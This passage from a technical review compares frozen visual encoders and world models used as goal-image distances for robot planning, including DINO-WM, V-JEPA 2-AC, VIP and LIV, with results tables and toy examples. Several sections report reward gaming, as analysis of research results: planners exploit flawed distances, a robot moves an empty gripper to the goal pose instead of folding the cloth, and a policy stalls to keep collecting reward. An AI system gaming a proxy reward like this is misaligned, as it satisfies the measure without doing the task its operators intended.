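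The two DINOv2 rows are the most informative comparison because both embeddings come from the same trained network. Success on Push-T doubled when the world model used patch embeddings instead of a global one. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the spatial detail that a global embedding loses. But the patch version also has 196 times as many numbers, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain comes from spatial detail and how much from the larger size. In Maze, where only the position of a ball matters, one vector was enough for every encoder.

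Changing the encoder changes both the distance to the goal and what the predictor has to learn. Either could explain R3M's low success rate of 0.42, so that result alone doesn't show how well R3M works as a distance reward. Zhou and colleagues also used the 18-layer version of R3M, which is smaller than the 50-layer version in Nair and colleagues' experiments. The comparison did not include VIP or LIV.

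The method needs no reward and no demonstration of the new goal, but it needs many recorded trajectories. Zhou and colleagues used 2,000 random trajectories for Maze. For Push-T, they made 18,500 by replaying expert demonstrations with added noise, and they chose goals reachable within 25 simulator steps. DreamerV3, an older world model that learns its own encoder, matched DINO-WM in Maze and Wall but had a success rate of only 0.30 on Push-T. It normally learns from rewards, which Zhou and colleagues withheld to make the comparison fair. All these tests used the layouts and object shapes of the training data, and success rates fall when those change.

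### Two sources of error

A distance reward such as VIP's compares the goal with a real camera image. DINO-WM's planner compares it with a prediction, which adds a second way to fail. Let z_T be the embedding of the image the robot actually sees after carrying out the plan. The triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, gives

‖ z_T − z_g ‖ ≤ ‖ ẑ_T − z_g ‖ + ‖ z_T − ẑ_T ‖

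The planner minimises only the first term on the right. DINO-WM squares this term, which doesn't change how the candidates rank. The second term is the prediction error. If the model predicts that a plan will end at distance 1 from the goal but the prediction is off by 6, the robot could end at distance 7. A search for the smallest predicted distance can even favour action sequences whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly.

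A distance reward on real images measures the left side directly, so prediction errors can't affect it. With both methods, though, a small distance on the left doesn't guarantee that the robot has done the task.

Prediction error alone can make planning fail. Zhou and colleagues trained the Push-T predictor on different amounts of data while keeping the frozen DINOv2 encoder and the rule for measuring distance to the goal the same. The success rate was 0.08 with 200 trajectories, 0.48 with 1,000 and 0.92 with 18,500.

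Zhang and Li separated the two errors more directly. They used released DINO-WM models, again with frozen DINOv2, and executed 64 candidate sequences from the last round of a small CEM search in each of 144 episodes. They ranked the candidates twice, first by the predicted embedding and then by the embedding of the image each candidate actually led to. Their measure is 0 if the top-ranked candidate is always the best one and 1 if the ranking does no better than a random pick.

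In the maze, using real images instead of the predictor's output cut the error from 0.59 to 0.08, so most of the error had come from the predictor. On Push-T, the error fell only from 0.57 to 0.51. Even with a perfect predictor, the planner would still have chosen poorly among those candidates, because the distance itself ranked them badly. In the two-room environment, the error fell from 0.50 to 0.42.

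These candidates are a hard test because CEM had already discarded the sequences that were easy to reject by distance. The same DINO-WM model still solved 68.8% of Push-T episodes with replanning and a wide search of 30 rounds of 300 sequences. After such a search without replanning, the top-ranked final candidate succeeded in 61.8% of episodes and a random final candidate in 60.4%. The distance had helped guide the search toward good sequences, but it barely helped choose among the final candidates.

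### From simulation to real arms

The clearest test of this kind of planning on a real robot uses a different frozen encoder. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder with about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. During training, the network had to predict the embeddings of hidden parts of each clip. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor with about 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a public dataset of a Franka robot arm. They call the result V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

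V-JEPA 2-AC also uses patch features, with 16 × 16 patches of 1,408 numbers each, but its training loss and planning cost both use the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences, instead of the squared distance. If one prediction is off by 3 in a single number and another is off by 1 in each of three numbers, both have an L1 distance of 3, but their squared distances are 9 and 3. Squaring therefore gives more weight to a large mismatch in a few patches, such as one object in the wrong place.

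Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC, with no further training, on Franka arms in two labs that do not appear in Droid. The system executed one action at a time, moving the arm at most about 13 cm, and replanned after each action. They ran ten trials of each task in each lab. Across both labs, V-JEPA 2-AC reached a target position in all trials, grasped a cup in 65% and a box in 25%, and picked up and placed the cup in 80% and the box in 65%. Octo, another policy that accepts goal images, which they had fine-tuned on Droid, picked up and placed the cup in 15% of trials and the box in 10%.

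The pick-and-place results depended on giving the robot three goal pictures instead of one: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The planner pursued the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4. In a comparison with a video-generation model, V-JEPA 2-AC looked only one action ahead, so a useful action had to bring the embedding closer to the goal immediately. A single picture of the finished task gives little guidance to an arm that must first grasp an object elsewhere.

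Planning took 16 seconds per action on one graphics card, or nearly five minutes for the 18 steps. The video-generation model took 4 minutes per action and failed every pick-and-place trial.

In one reaching test, Assran and colleagues mapped the predicted cost of different moves. The correct move was 10 cm, but the cost was lowest at about 5 cm. An arm minimizing this cost moves in the right direction but stops short, and replanning lets it cover the rest. The camera's position also mattered because the robot's base was often out of view, which left the model without a clear reference for the direction of a commanded movement. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before settling on one.

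### Which encoders, planners and distances work best

In *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from DINO-WM and varied one component at a time, keeping each visual encoder frozen. They tested navigation and manipulation in simulation. They also trained models on Droid and tested them, without further training, in Robocasa and on 16 videos of a real Franka arm.

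Among encoders of equal size, DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 clearly beat V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2. Terver and colleagues suggest that DINO features separate objects more sharply, so a moving object changes only a few patches and the predictor has less to learn. They recommend the small DINOv2 for simulated navigation and the large DINOv3 for real manipulation. DINOv3 helped only where the images looked realistic, and larger encoders did not improve results in the simpler simulations. The V-JEPA encoders in this comparison had about 300 million parameters, fewer than the encoder Assran and colleagues used on their robots.

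CEM was the best planner overall. Gradient-based planners, which repeatedly adjust the actions slightly to reduce the predicted distance, did very well on the Metaworld reaching tasks, where the arm can move straight to the goal. They did badly in mazes, where the ball may have to move away from the goal first. Zhou and colleagues had seen the same weakness in gradient-based planning with DINO-WM. Without replanning, gradient descent solved 22% of mazes and 28% of Push-T goals, compared with 80% and 86% for CEM. NeverGrad, a library of search methods, matched CEM on Droid and Robocasa without tuning.

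Terver and colleagues found that straight-line distance, or L2, beat L1 with every planner and model they tested. But they trained their predictors with a squared error, which may favour L2 at planning time, so the result doesn't show that V-JEPA 2-AC, which was trained with L1, would have done better with L2.

They combined the best choices and compared the result with DINO-WM and with a version of V-JEPA 2-AC that they had retrained after fixing a bug in its loss. The figures are success rates in percent, except in the last row, where no robot moved and the score reflects how closely the planned actions matched the recorded ones.

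| Test | DINO-WM | V-JEPA 2-AC | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 81.6 | – | 83.9 |
| Wall | 64.1 | – | 78.8 |
| Push-T | 66.0 | – | 70.2 |
| Metaworld, reach | 44.8 | – | 58.2 |
| Metaworld, reach around a wall | 35.1 | – | 41.6 |
| Robocasa, reach | 19.1 | 16.2 | 25.4 |
| Robocasa, place | 21.7 | 33.1 | 30.7 |
| Franka videos (action score) | 39.4 | 42.9 | 48.2 |

The 66.0% that Terver and colleagues measured for DINO-WM on Push-T is well below the 90% that Zhou and colleagues reported. The cause of the gap is unclear, because Terver and colleagues averaged success over the last stretch of training and other details of the two evaluations may differ. Zhang and Li's 68.8% came from the same release of models, so it is not fully independent, but it also suggests that users should expect less than 90%.

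In the first five rows, the best combination used the same small, frozen DINOv2 as DINO-WM. Its gains, including almost 15 points on Wall, came with changes to the predictor and its training. One change was to train the predictor on its own output for two steps so that it learned to handle its own errors, since planning also feeds its predictions back to it. On Robocasa and the Franka videos, the encoder changed as well. The Robocasa reaching scores varied by about 8 to 17 points, depending on the system, so the three systems can't be ranked on that task.

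Terver and colleagues also found that giving the models the robot's joint or position readings helped consistently where they could test it. Without these readings, the arm in Metaworld got close to the goal and then oscillated, because the last small movements barely changed the distance between the visual embeddings. With them, the planning cost also includes the distance between the predicted readings and the goal's. The network that embeds the readings is trained along with the predictor, so in these models only the visual part of the goal space is frozen.

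## Does distance to the goal image work as a robot's reward?

When DINO-WM fails, the cause may be the world model's prediction or the distance. In the VIP paper, Ma and colleagues tested the distance without relying on predictions. They ran every candidate action sequence in the simulator, so they measured each distance from an image of the actual outcome.

### Planning in a simulated kitchen

The test used FrankaKitchen, a simulated kitchen in which a robot arm opens doors, turns knobs and flips switches. Each frozen encoder had 108 runs, one for each combination of 12 tasks, three camera positions and three random seeds. The goal image was the last frame of a successful demonstration. Easier runs started from the 20th frame of that demonstration, usually with the gripper close to the object, and lasted 50 steps. Harder runs started with the gripper above the edge of the stove and lasted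 100 steps.

Before each action, the MPPI planner tried 32 sequences of 12 actions. VIP's reward for each step is the change in distance to the goal, so the intermediate distances cancel when the rewards are added up, and a sequence's score depends only on how close its last image is to the goal.

VIP solved about 30% of the runs in the easier setting and was the only encoder to make real progress in the harder one. The other encoders were R3M, CLIP and two ResNets trained on ImageNet, all with 50-layer networks. When Ma and colleagues gave the planner more sequences to choose from, VIP's success rate rose to as much as 44%. R3M and the standard ImageNet ResNet often did worse with the larger search, which the researchers describe as reward hacking.

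VIP's training videos don't explain its lead. Two other encoders trained on the same dataset, Ego4D, made poor rewards. One was trained with a contrastive method and the other by filling in hidden parts of images. The second improved with more search but stayed far below VIP.

Even at its best, VIP failed in more than half the runs, and errors in a world model can't explain this because none was used. Some of the failures at 30% came from too little search, since more search fixed them. The rest could come from the reward or from the limits of a 12-step search. Running the same planner on a hand-written reward would help separate these causes, but the paper doesn't report such a run.

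### Why more search can make things worse

Suppose that one candidate in 100 opens the microwave and ends at distance 4 from the goal image in the encoder's space. One in 1,000 leaves the door shut but hides it behind the arm, and ends at distance 3. All the others end further away. The planner picks the candidate with the smallest distance, so it succeeds only if it has drawn at least one candidate that opens the door and none that hides it.

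| Candidates | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 32 | 27% |
| 200 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |

A small search rarely finds the false candidate, while a large one almost always finds and selects it. If the encoder had placed the hidden door at distance 5, more search could only have helped. VIP's steady improvement therefore suggests that such false candidates are rarer or score worse with VIP, at least within the search sizes tested.

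More search can also hurt when there is no false goal. A planner that looks 12 steps ahead may find a path that gets slightly closer to the goal image but leaves the gripper stuck behind an open door. A weaker search might have missed that path by luck. Ma and colleagues blame local minima, positions from which every short move increases the distance, but false goals could also explain their results.

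Two further measurements support their view that the other encoders gave poor guidance. On recordings of real-robot demonstrations, VIP gave a small positive reward to about 20% more steps than R3M did, and it gave almost none of the extreme rewards, positive or negative, that R3M produced. A search for the best score tends to pick out extreme values.

The other measurement was the pose error of the arm and of the object, relative to the goal image, after each step. With VIP, both errors fell fairly reliably across tasks and cameras. With several of the other encoders, the arm's error rose on average, even though the planner was choosing the images that those encoders placed nearest the goal.

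### Learning by trial and error

Ma and colleagues also trained policies on the distance reward in the same kitchen, for 500,000 steps in the easier setting and a million in the harder one. Each frozen encoder supplied both the policy's visual input and its reward. Policies using VIP succeeded about 40% of the time, well ahead of those using the other encoders.

One comparison isolates the reward's effect. When the policies kept VIP's embeddings as input but received a reward only for completing the task, they solved nothing. Replacing the embeddings with the simulator's exact state didn't fix this. VIP's distance evidently gave the policies useful information about which way to go. But a reward given only on completion is a weak baseline, and beating it doesn't show that the distance correctly indicates where to stop.

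The 40% is also based on the best result each policy had reached so far, so a policy that learned to open a cupboard and later lost the ability would keep its earlier score. This could hide failures caused by false high points in the reward, which a policy may find only after it has learned to do the task.

### Reweighting demonstrations on a real arm

For the real robot, Ma and colleagues used reward-weighted regression, which learns from recordings alone. Ordinary imitation, or behaviour cloning, trains the policy to give a high probability to every recorded action. Reward-weighted regression does the same but counts some actions more than others, by minimising

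L = − mean of [ e^(τ·R) · log π(action | embedding) ]

Here R is the distance reward for the recorded step, π is the probability the policy gives to the recorded action, and τ sets how much the reward matters. With τ = 0.1, a step with reward 3 gets a weight of 1.35 and a step with reward −1 gets 0.90, so the first counts 1.5 times as much. With τ = 1, the first counts 55 times as much. Setting τ to 0 gives ordinary imitation.

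The robot learned a separate policy for each of four tasks, and each policy had ten test trials. Both encoders were frozen. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Task | VIP, reweighted | VIP, imitation | R3M, reweighted | R3M, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 100 | 50 | 80 | 10 |
| Push a bottle to a line | 90 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Put a toy melon on a plate | 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
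| Fold a towel | 90 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Ten trials give only a rough estimate of the success rate in any one cell. Nine successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, and seven with a rate from 35% to 93%. Two equally good policies would often differ by as much as VIP and R3M did on the bottle. Chance is unlikely to explain the larger gaps on the melon and the towel. Across the four tasks, reweighting with VIP raised the number of successes from 13 in 40 to 34 in 40, which is good evidence that VIP's weights helped these policies.

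The table is weaker evidence that VIP's reward is better than R3M's. The R3M policies also used R3M to encode their visual input, and they failed on the melon and towel tasks under plain imitation too. The weights from R3M's reward may have been poor, or a policy with that input and so few demonstrations may have failed with any weights. Training a policy with VIP's input and R3M's weights would distinguish these explanations. Both encoders also used the same τ, but their distances need not be on the same scale, so the reweighting may have been mild for one and strong for the other.

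Reweighting gives a policy little opportunity for reward hacking because it can only favour some recorded actions over others. For three of the tasks, every recording showed a person successfully guiding the arm through the task. The drawer task was a harder test of the reward, because its data mixed 10 demonstrations with 20 failed attempts. For each task, Ma and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the last frames of all the demonstrations and used the average as the goal, rather than a single photograph.

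### Agreement with hand-written rewards

FrankaKitchen comes with a carefully tuned, hand-written reward based on the exact positions of the arm and the objects. Ma and colleagues compared it with the embedding reward at each step of their planning runs in the easier setting. For 8 of the 12 tasks, VIP's reward correlated strongly with the hand-written one from at least one camera, with an R² as high as 0.95 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship).

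Eight of the twelve tasks had a strong correlation from at least one of the three cameras, which guarantees a strong correlation in only 8 of the 36 combinations of task and camera. No camera was good enough for the other four tasks, so at least 12 combinations lacked one. The same task with the same frozen encoder can therefore have a useful reward from the left camera and a poor one from the right. Someone setting up a real robot would have no hand-written reward to check against, so they would have to find the good camera by watching the robot succeed or fail.

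The agreement was also strongest in runs where VIP's planner solved the task. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that VIP solves tasks the way a person would. But it also means the agreement was weaker in failed runs, so the reward may be less reliable for detecting failures.

### LIV's falling curves and its planning results

In the LIV paper, Ma and colleagues first checked the frozen encoder on videos it had not seen. In their examples of people working in kitchens, the distance to the last frame and the distance to the written description both fell as the task went on. Both also fell in some robot videos. In one, a robot puts a hat on a bottle, and both distance curves have a bump in the middle where the robot lifts the hat higher than it needs to.

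On the researchers' own table-top robot and in FrankaKitchen, the image distances still tracked progress reasonably well, but the sentence distances no longer did.

Distances like these are well suited to recorded demonstrations. *Universal Visual Decomposer* (2023) used R3M, VIP and LIV to split long kitchen demonstrations into subgoals for imitation. Policies trained with the subgoals did better on unfamiliar sequences of tasks, with the largest relative gains from VIP and LIV. But when the distance to the goal image falls during a successful video, that shows only that the encoder recognises success, and a planner will also visit situations that no demonstrator would have filmed.

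Ma and colleagues tested this by planning toward goals described in sentences. In FrankaKitchen, they again ran candidate action sequences in the simulator itself, and began each search with a scripted movement that brought the gripper near the object. In MetaWorld, they used a table with a drawer, a tap and two mugs, and a learned video model predicted the outcomes. The results table shows success rates in percent. LOREL is an older method that trains a classifier on robot data to judge whether a change in the scene completes an instruction.

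| Source of the score | FrankaKitchen | MetaWorld |
|---|---|---|
| LIV, pretrained | 1.3 | 29.7 |
| LIV, trained further on robot data | 20.0 | 55.2 |
| CLIP, pretrained | 0.0 | 18.2 |
| R3M's language score, pretrained | 8.8 | 18.3 |
| LOREL | 9.6 | 47.9 |

LIV's encoders stayed fixed during planning in both rows. Without extra training, LIV was almost useless in the kitchen, despite the scripted start. With extra training, it did best in both settings. Its kitchen score then fell from 20% to zero when the researchers gave it random instructions, so it was at least using the words. R3M's 8.8% doesn't show that R3M used the instructions, because it did just as well with random ones.

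The LIV paper also repeats the search-budget test in MetaWorld, with three rounds of CEM instead of one. Pretrained LIV improved from 29.7% to 34%, CLIP fell from 18.2% to 14.7%, and R3M barely changed, from 18.3% to 18.1%. Ma and colleagues conclude that the stronger planner exploited flaws in the weaker rewards. These numbers are weak support for that conclusion. CLIP's 3.5-point drop is smaller than the 4.4-point uncertainty they report for its one-round result, and a search through a learned video model can exploit the model's mistakes as well as the reward's. The kitchen test in the VIP paper remains the better evidence.

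### Does the arm's position dominate the distance?

A goal image taken from the end of a demonstration shows the arm's final pose as well as the finished task. Because the arm is often the largest moving thing in view, a policy could earn most of its reward by matching that pose without touching the object.

The developers' results don't rule out that VIP's reward mainly pulls the arm toward its final pose. The arm's error and the object's error fell together, as they would in any run that solved the task. VIP's reward also correlated highly with a hand-written reward, but that reward includes a term for the arm's pose, so the correlation could come partly from the arm. For the encoders that drove the arm's error up, a simple pull toward the arm's final pose can't be the main explanation of failure, because it would have lowered that error.

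The closest later evidence comes from tests on a real Franka arm in Verghese and Atkeson (2026), *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*. They started with policies trained on 10 demonstrations and let each practise for 100 episodes, with rewards from either an off-the-shelf VIP encoder or their own method. They describe no further training of VIP. Their method learns from human video how points on the relevant object should move next, and rewards the robot when the points move that way. In both cases the policy used a frozen DINOv2 to process images, so VIP affected only the reward. The figures are average success rates in percent over three training runs.

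| | Open microwave | Fold cloth | Wipe counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 45.0 | 45.0 | 40.0 |
| After practice with VIP's reward | 23.3 | 8.3 | 21.7 |
| After practice with the object-motion reward | 76.7 | 73.3 | 56.7 |

Practising with VIP's reward made the robot worse on average at all three tasks, but results varied widely between runs. If each run had 20 test trials, only these success rates match the reported averages and spreads: 60%, 10% and 0% for the microwave, and 25%, 0% and 0% for the cloth. So VIP's reward probably improved the microwave policy in one run.

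The most telling failure came in the cloth task, where the robot had to grasp one corner, carry it to the opposite corner and put it down. The goal image showed the gripper above the two stacked corners. In one run, the robot learned to skip the grasp, move its empty gripper straight to the opposite corner and stop. Verghese and Atkeson conclude that VIP had "fixated on the robot's position". In a failed microwave episode, the robot missed the handle and pulled back anyway. VIP still gave it some positive reward, while the object-motion reward gave none because the door hadn't moved.

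This result calls for caution because VIP, the rival method, is a general-purpose encoder, whereas the object-motion model was trained separately for each task. A hundred episodes is also very little practice. In simulation, with 300,000 steps, VIP's reward did about as well as a hand-written one at opening a cabinet, although it did worse at opening a microwave. But the simulated curves show the best policy so far, as in the VIP paper, while the real-robot table shows the last one, so the curves can't show a policy getting worse with practice. The microwave policies trained with VIP's reward repeatedly improved and then got worse.

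The object-motion reward also had a loophole. In early tests, the robot kept handling the object to collect more reward and avoided finishing the task, because finishing ended the episode. Verghese and Atkeson fixed this by subtracting one from every reward. Stalling like this earns nothing under VIP's reward, since the rewards for moving back and forth add up to zero.

One run with an empty gripper shows that the arm can dominate VIP's distance, but not how often it does. Neither the VIP and LIV papers nor Verghese and Atkeson report a controlled test. Such a test would take little work, since it needs only the goal image and two other pictures from the same camera. One would show the cloth folded and the arm back at its starting position, and the other would show the cloth flat and the arm in its final position. If the encoder places the picture of the flat cloth closer to the goal image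 than the picture of the folded cloth, the arm affects the distance more than the cloth does for that task and camera.

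## Why can a wrong outcome lie close to the goal in the embedding?

Information contained in an embedding can have almost no effect on the distance between embeddings. An encoder could therefore place an image of the flat cloth closer to the goal image than an image of the folded cloth, even if its embeddings contain information about the fold.

Suppose a robot has to open the right drawer of a two-drawer cabinet, and each image has an embedding of two numbers. The first is how far the gripper reaches towards the cabinet, from 0 (withdrawn) to 1 (at a handle). The second is 0.1 if the right drawer is open and 0 if it is shut. The goal photograph shows the right drawer open with the gripper still on its handle, so its embedding is (1, 0.1).

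| Outcome | Embedding | Distance to goal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing done, arm withdrawn | (0, 0) | 1.005 |
| Left drawer open, gripper on its handle | (1, 0) | 0.1 |
| Right drawer open, arm withdrawn | (0, 0.1) | 1.0 |
| Right drawer open, gripper on its handle | (1, 0.1) | 0 |

Opening the wrong drawer ends ten times closer to the goal than opening the right one and withdrawing the arm. VIP rewards each reduction in distance, so the total reward is 0.905 for the wrong drawer and 0.005 for the right one. Yet a linear decoder, which computes a weighted sum of an embedding's numbers, can determine without error whether the right drawer is open. It multiplies the second number by 10, which gives 1 for open and 0 for shut.

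An image identical to the goal photograph still has the smallest distance, so a robot that reproduced the scene exactly would complete the task. The low weight matters when the robot has to choose between imperfect outcomes.

The encoder that recorded only the summed movement of two mugs had a different fault. Its embedding did not preserve which mug had moved, so no decoder could recover that information. Testing the embedding with a decoder would reveal this fault but not the one with the drawer.

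### How much weight a fact carries

In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call this weight the metric leverage of a direction in the embedding. They define it as the average amount the direction adds to the squared distance between two randomly chosen embeddings. For the principal directions, along which the embeddings' coordinates are uncorrelated, it equals twice the variance along each direction.

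In the drawer example, suppose the gripper is withdrawn half the time and the drawer is open half the time, independently. The variances are 0.25 for the gripper and 0.0025 for the drawer, so their leverages are 0.5 and 0.005, and the gripper accounts for 99% of the average squared distance. A decoder can compensate by scaling up the drawer's smaller number, but the distance formula uses both numbers as they are.

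Hu and colleagues then prove that even perfect decodability guarantees almost nothing about distances. Their construction is an embedding of N independent, normally distributed numbers. Of these, n hold the task state, shrunk by a factor α, and the rest have nothing to do with the task. A linear decoder recovers the state exactly by dividing by α. But the correlation between squared embedding distances and squared task-state distances is only

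1 / √( 1 + (N − n) / (α⁴ · n) )

With two numbers, one of them relevant, the correlation is 0.71 when both have equal weight (α = 1), 0.24 when α is 0.5 and 0.01 when α is 0.1. In a large embedding, the correlation can be low even if the task state isn't scaled down. If 3 of 192 numbers hold the task state at full weight, the formula gives a correlation of 1/8, because the 189 irrelevant numbers outweigh them.

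The proof shows only that such embeddings are possible. To test trained encoders, Hu and colleagues took pairs of images from five simulated tasks and compared the distances between their embeddings with the distances between the true states. They tested DINO-WM, which uses a frozen DINOv2 encoder, and LeWorldModel, which trains its encoder together with the world model. Decoders could read most of the task state from both models' embeddings. The table reports Spearman correlations, which compare rankings, so 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Success rates are percentages averaged over five search budgets.

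| Task | Correlation, LeWorldModel | Correlation, DINO-WM | Success, LeWorldModel | Success, DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13 | 0.70 | 63.9 | 51.7 |
| Reacher | 0.18 | 0.46 | 78.8 | 73.3 |
| Cube | 0.00 | 0.46 | 64.3 | 62.5 |
| Two-Room | 0.41 | 0.85 | 82.5 | 98.2 |
| PointMaze | 0.52 | 0.50 | 80.9 | 90.4 |

The frozen encoder's distances followed the task state better on four of the five tasks, so freezing does not explain why distances can be uninformative. DINO-WM still planned worse than LeWorldModel on Push-T, probably because its predictions were worse there. Relative to the typical spread of outcomes, its prediction error was eight times LeWorldModel's.

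A correlation of 0.70 on Push-T is consistent with Zhang and Li's finding that DINO-WM's distance ranked the final candidates badly on the same task. The correlation covers random pairs of images, many of them far apart. A measure can separate those pairs well and still badly rank the candidates left at the end of a search, because their distances to the goal are similar.

Hu and colleagues also tested this distinction by retraining LeWorldModel with one of two extra losses. One made the true state easy to decode, and the other made embedding distances correlate with distances between states. In Two-Room, the decoding loss raised the success rate only from 82.5% to 83.3%, while the distance loss raised it to 92.7%. On Push-T, the two versions did about equally well, at 69.1% and 68.3%. Neither encoder was frozen while the world model learned, so these results are evidence about planning with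 straight-line distance, not about DINOv2 or VIP.

### When the distance does track the task

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, state a condition under which embedding distance is a fair substitute for distance in the task. Let t(a, b) be how much two images differ in what the task cares about, such as the position of a block, and d(a, b) the distance between their embeddings. The condition, called bounded distortion, is that two positive constants exist with

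k₁ · t(a, b) ≤ d(a, b) ≤ k₂ · t(a, b)

for every pair of images that matters during planning.

Suppose k₁ is 1 and k₂ is 3. An outcome that leaves the block 1 cm from its target lies between 1 and 3 from the goal in the embedding, and one that leaves it 2 cm away lies between 2 and 6. The worse outcome can therefore lie closer to the goal in the embedding. An outcome 4 cm away lies at least 4 from the goal, so it always ranks behind the 1 cm outcome. In general, the condition guarantees the order of two outcomes only if one is more than k₂/k₁ times as far from the goal as the other.

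The drawer embedding fails the condition. If the task is only to open the right drawer, opening it and withdrawing the arm leaves a task distance of 0 and an embedding distance of 1, and no k₂ satisfies 1 ≤ k₂ · 0. To meet the condition, an embedding distance must not depend on anything irrelevant to the task. No single fixed distance can meet it for every task, because the arm's final position is irrelevant to opening a drawer but determines success in a reaching task.

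If the arm's position counts as part of the task, the condition holds, but the guarantee is weak. Suppose a fully extended arm and an open drawer each count as one unit of task distance. Then k₁ is 0.1 and k₂ is 1, so the order of two outcomes is certain only if one is more than ten times as far from the goal as the other.

Accurate prediction doesn't solve this. If the second number in every drawer embedding is multiplied by 20, the goal becomes (1, 2). The wrong drawer is then at distance 2 from the goal and the right drawer with the arm withdrawn is at distance 1, which reverses their order. A predictor that was exact before is still exact if its predictions are rescaled in the same way. Sommer and Schilling (2026) prove in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* that whenever two goals lie in different directions from the current state, either goal can be the closer one, by any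 ratio, depending on which of two equally exact world models is used. With a frozen encoder, pretraining has already set these scales, and improving the predictor can't change them.

Li and colleagues tested DINO-WM with different frozen encoders, and they use bounded distortion to explain a puzzling result. With MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images, the predictor's loss was about a hundredth of its loss with DINOv2, but planning succeeded less often. On Push-T, the success rate was 0.72 with MAE and 0.90 with DINOv2. In the Wall environment, it was 0.56 with MAE and 0.90 with DINOv2.

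Distortion is a plausible cause, but the researchers did not measure k₁ or k₂ for either encoder. The losses also can't be compared directly, since an encoder with smaller embedding values gives a smaller loss for the same mistake. MAE did better than DINOv2 at gathering particles, so neither encoder's distances are better for every task.

Hu and colleagues offer a guarantee based on correlation, which tolerates a few badly placed outcomes. It limits how much further from the goal the chosen candidate can be than the best one available, measured by squared distance in the task state. One part of the limit grows with prediction error. The other is

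2 · s · √( M · (1 − ρ) )

where M is the number of candidates, s is the standard deviation of their squared task distances, and ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of squared distance across those candidates. With 300 candidates and a correlation of 0.99, this part alone comes to about 3.5 standard deviations. A planner may do far better than that in practice, but even an excellent correlation doesn't guarantee a good choice.

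### Across a wall

In a maze, the right measure of progress is the length of the shortest open route to the goal. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) compares that length with embedding distance in two simulated environments. A ball has to pass through a doorway to reach the other room in DotWall, and travel around a U-shaped corridor in PointMaze.

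They drew the ball at every permitted position, encoded each image and coloured that position on a map by the distance between the image's embedding and the goal image's embedding. No world model was involved, so prediction errors could not affect the result. They made maps for two frozen encoders, DINOv2 and I-JEPA, which learned from photographs by predicting the embeddings of hidden regions.

Near the goal, the maps were often a good guide. Further away, the embedding distances from both encoders did not follow the order of the true route lengths. Some positions on the far side of a wall were close to the goal in the embedding, and moving towards the only opening did not reliably reduce the embedding distance.

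One possible reason is that the distance between patch features may not reflect how far an object is from its goal position. Suppose that moving a ball changes only the patches it leaves and enters. Any image with the ball in the wrong place then differs from the goal image in two patches, the one where the ball is and the one where it should be. The embedding distance is therefore the same whether the ball is two patches from the goal or ten, and it falls only when the ball is very close to the goal. In real encoders, each patch feature also carries some information about the rest of the image, so the distance does vary with the ball's position, but nothing in pretraining makes it shrink as the ball approaches the goal.

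Mylonas and Spyropoulos measured the errors for I-JEPA across 16 combinations of goal and wall layout. For pairs of positions across the wall from the goal, the embedding placed the one with the shorter route closer to the goal in 48.5% of cases, which is about chance. Over the whole map, the figure was 71.9%. Near the doorway, 39.2% of the steps that shortened the route to the goal increased the embedding distance to it.

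Planning mostly failed where these maps were misleading. With the raw I-JEPA distance, the ball reached 21 of 25 goals in its own room but only 6 of 25 in the other room. With a learned distance and the same encoder, world model and planner settings, it reached 24 of 25 in the other room, so most of these failures came from the raw distance.

Frozen features don't always fail at doorways. In Hu and colleagues' tests, DINO-WM solved 98.2% of the Two-Room episodes, and its feature distances correlated at 0.85 with distances between true positions. Terver and colleagues measured a much lower success rate in the similar Wall environment. The outcome depends on the encoder, the layout and how far away the goals are.

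*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) examines more closely how straight-line distance fails in LeWorldModel, though that model's encoder was trained jointly with the world model. The paper maps distances in a two-room environment. For one goal, the Spearman correlation between embedding distance and route length was 0.91 at positions within 12 pixels of the goal, but −0.17 over the whole map. The maps had false basins, which are regions far from the goal with a smaller embedding distance to it than their surroundings. In every failed episode, the agent got stuck in one place. The success rate fell from 91% for goals 25 steps away to 27% for goals 75 steps away.

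The embedding still contained the agent's position. Using methods that look only at each embedding's nearest neighbours, You and colleagues recovered a recognisable floor plan of both rooms. They compare the embeddings to a curved sheet. On a rolled-up map, for example, a straight line between two points can be short even if the places they show are far apart.

Recovering straight-line positions would not be enough either, because straight-line distance understates the path to the goal when a wall is in the way. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) studied LeWorldModel in the same kind of environment. The objective that best predicted spatial distance scored 0.99 on that measure and gave a planning success rate of 88%, while another objective scored 0.82 but reached 98%.

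### What a longer horizon can and cannot fix

Suppose the ball is behind a wall, at an embedding distance of 4 from the goal image, and the distance after each step of the shortest route is 5, 6, 5, 3 and 0. A planner that looks two steps ahead keeps the ball still, because the route would raise the distance to 6. If it looked four steps ahead, it would take the route, because the distance falls to 3 by then.

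Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, measured how much this helps. They trained predictors on five frozen encoders, including DINOv2 and V-JEPA 2, and tested them on manipulation tasks in Meta-World. From a point in an expert demonstration, they compared the expert's next five steps with 100 random sequences. They scored each sequence by the smallest distance between any of its predicted embeddings and the embedding of an image from later in the demonstration. They counted the score as reliable if, on average, no more than 10% of the random sequences beat the expert.

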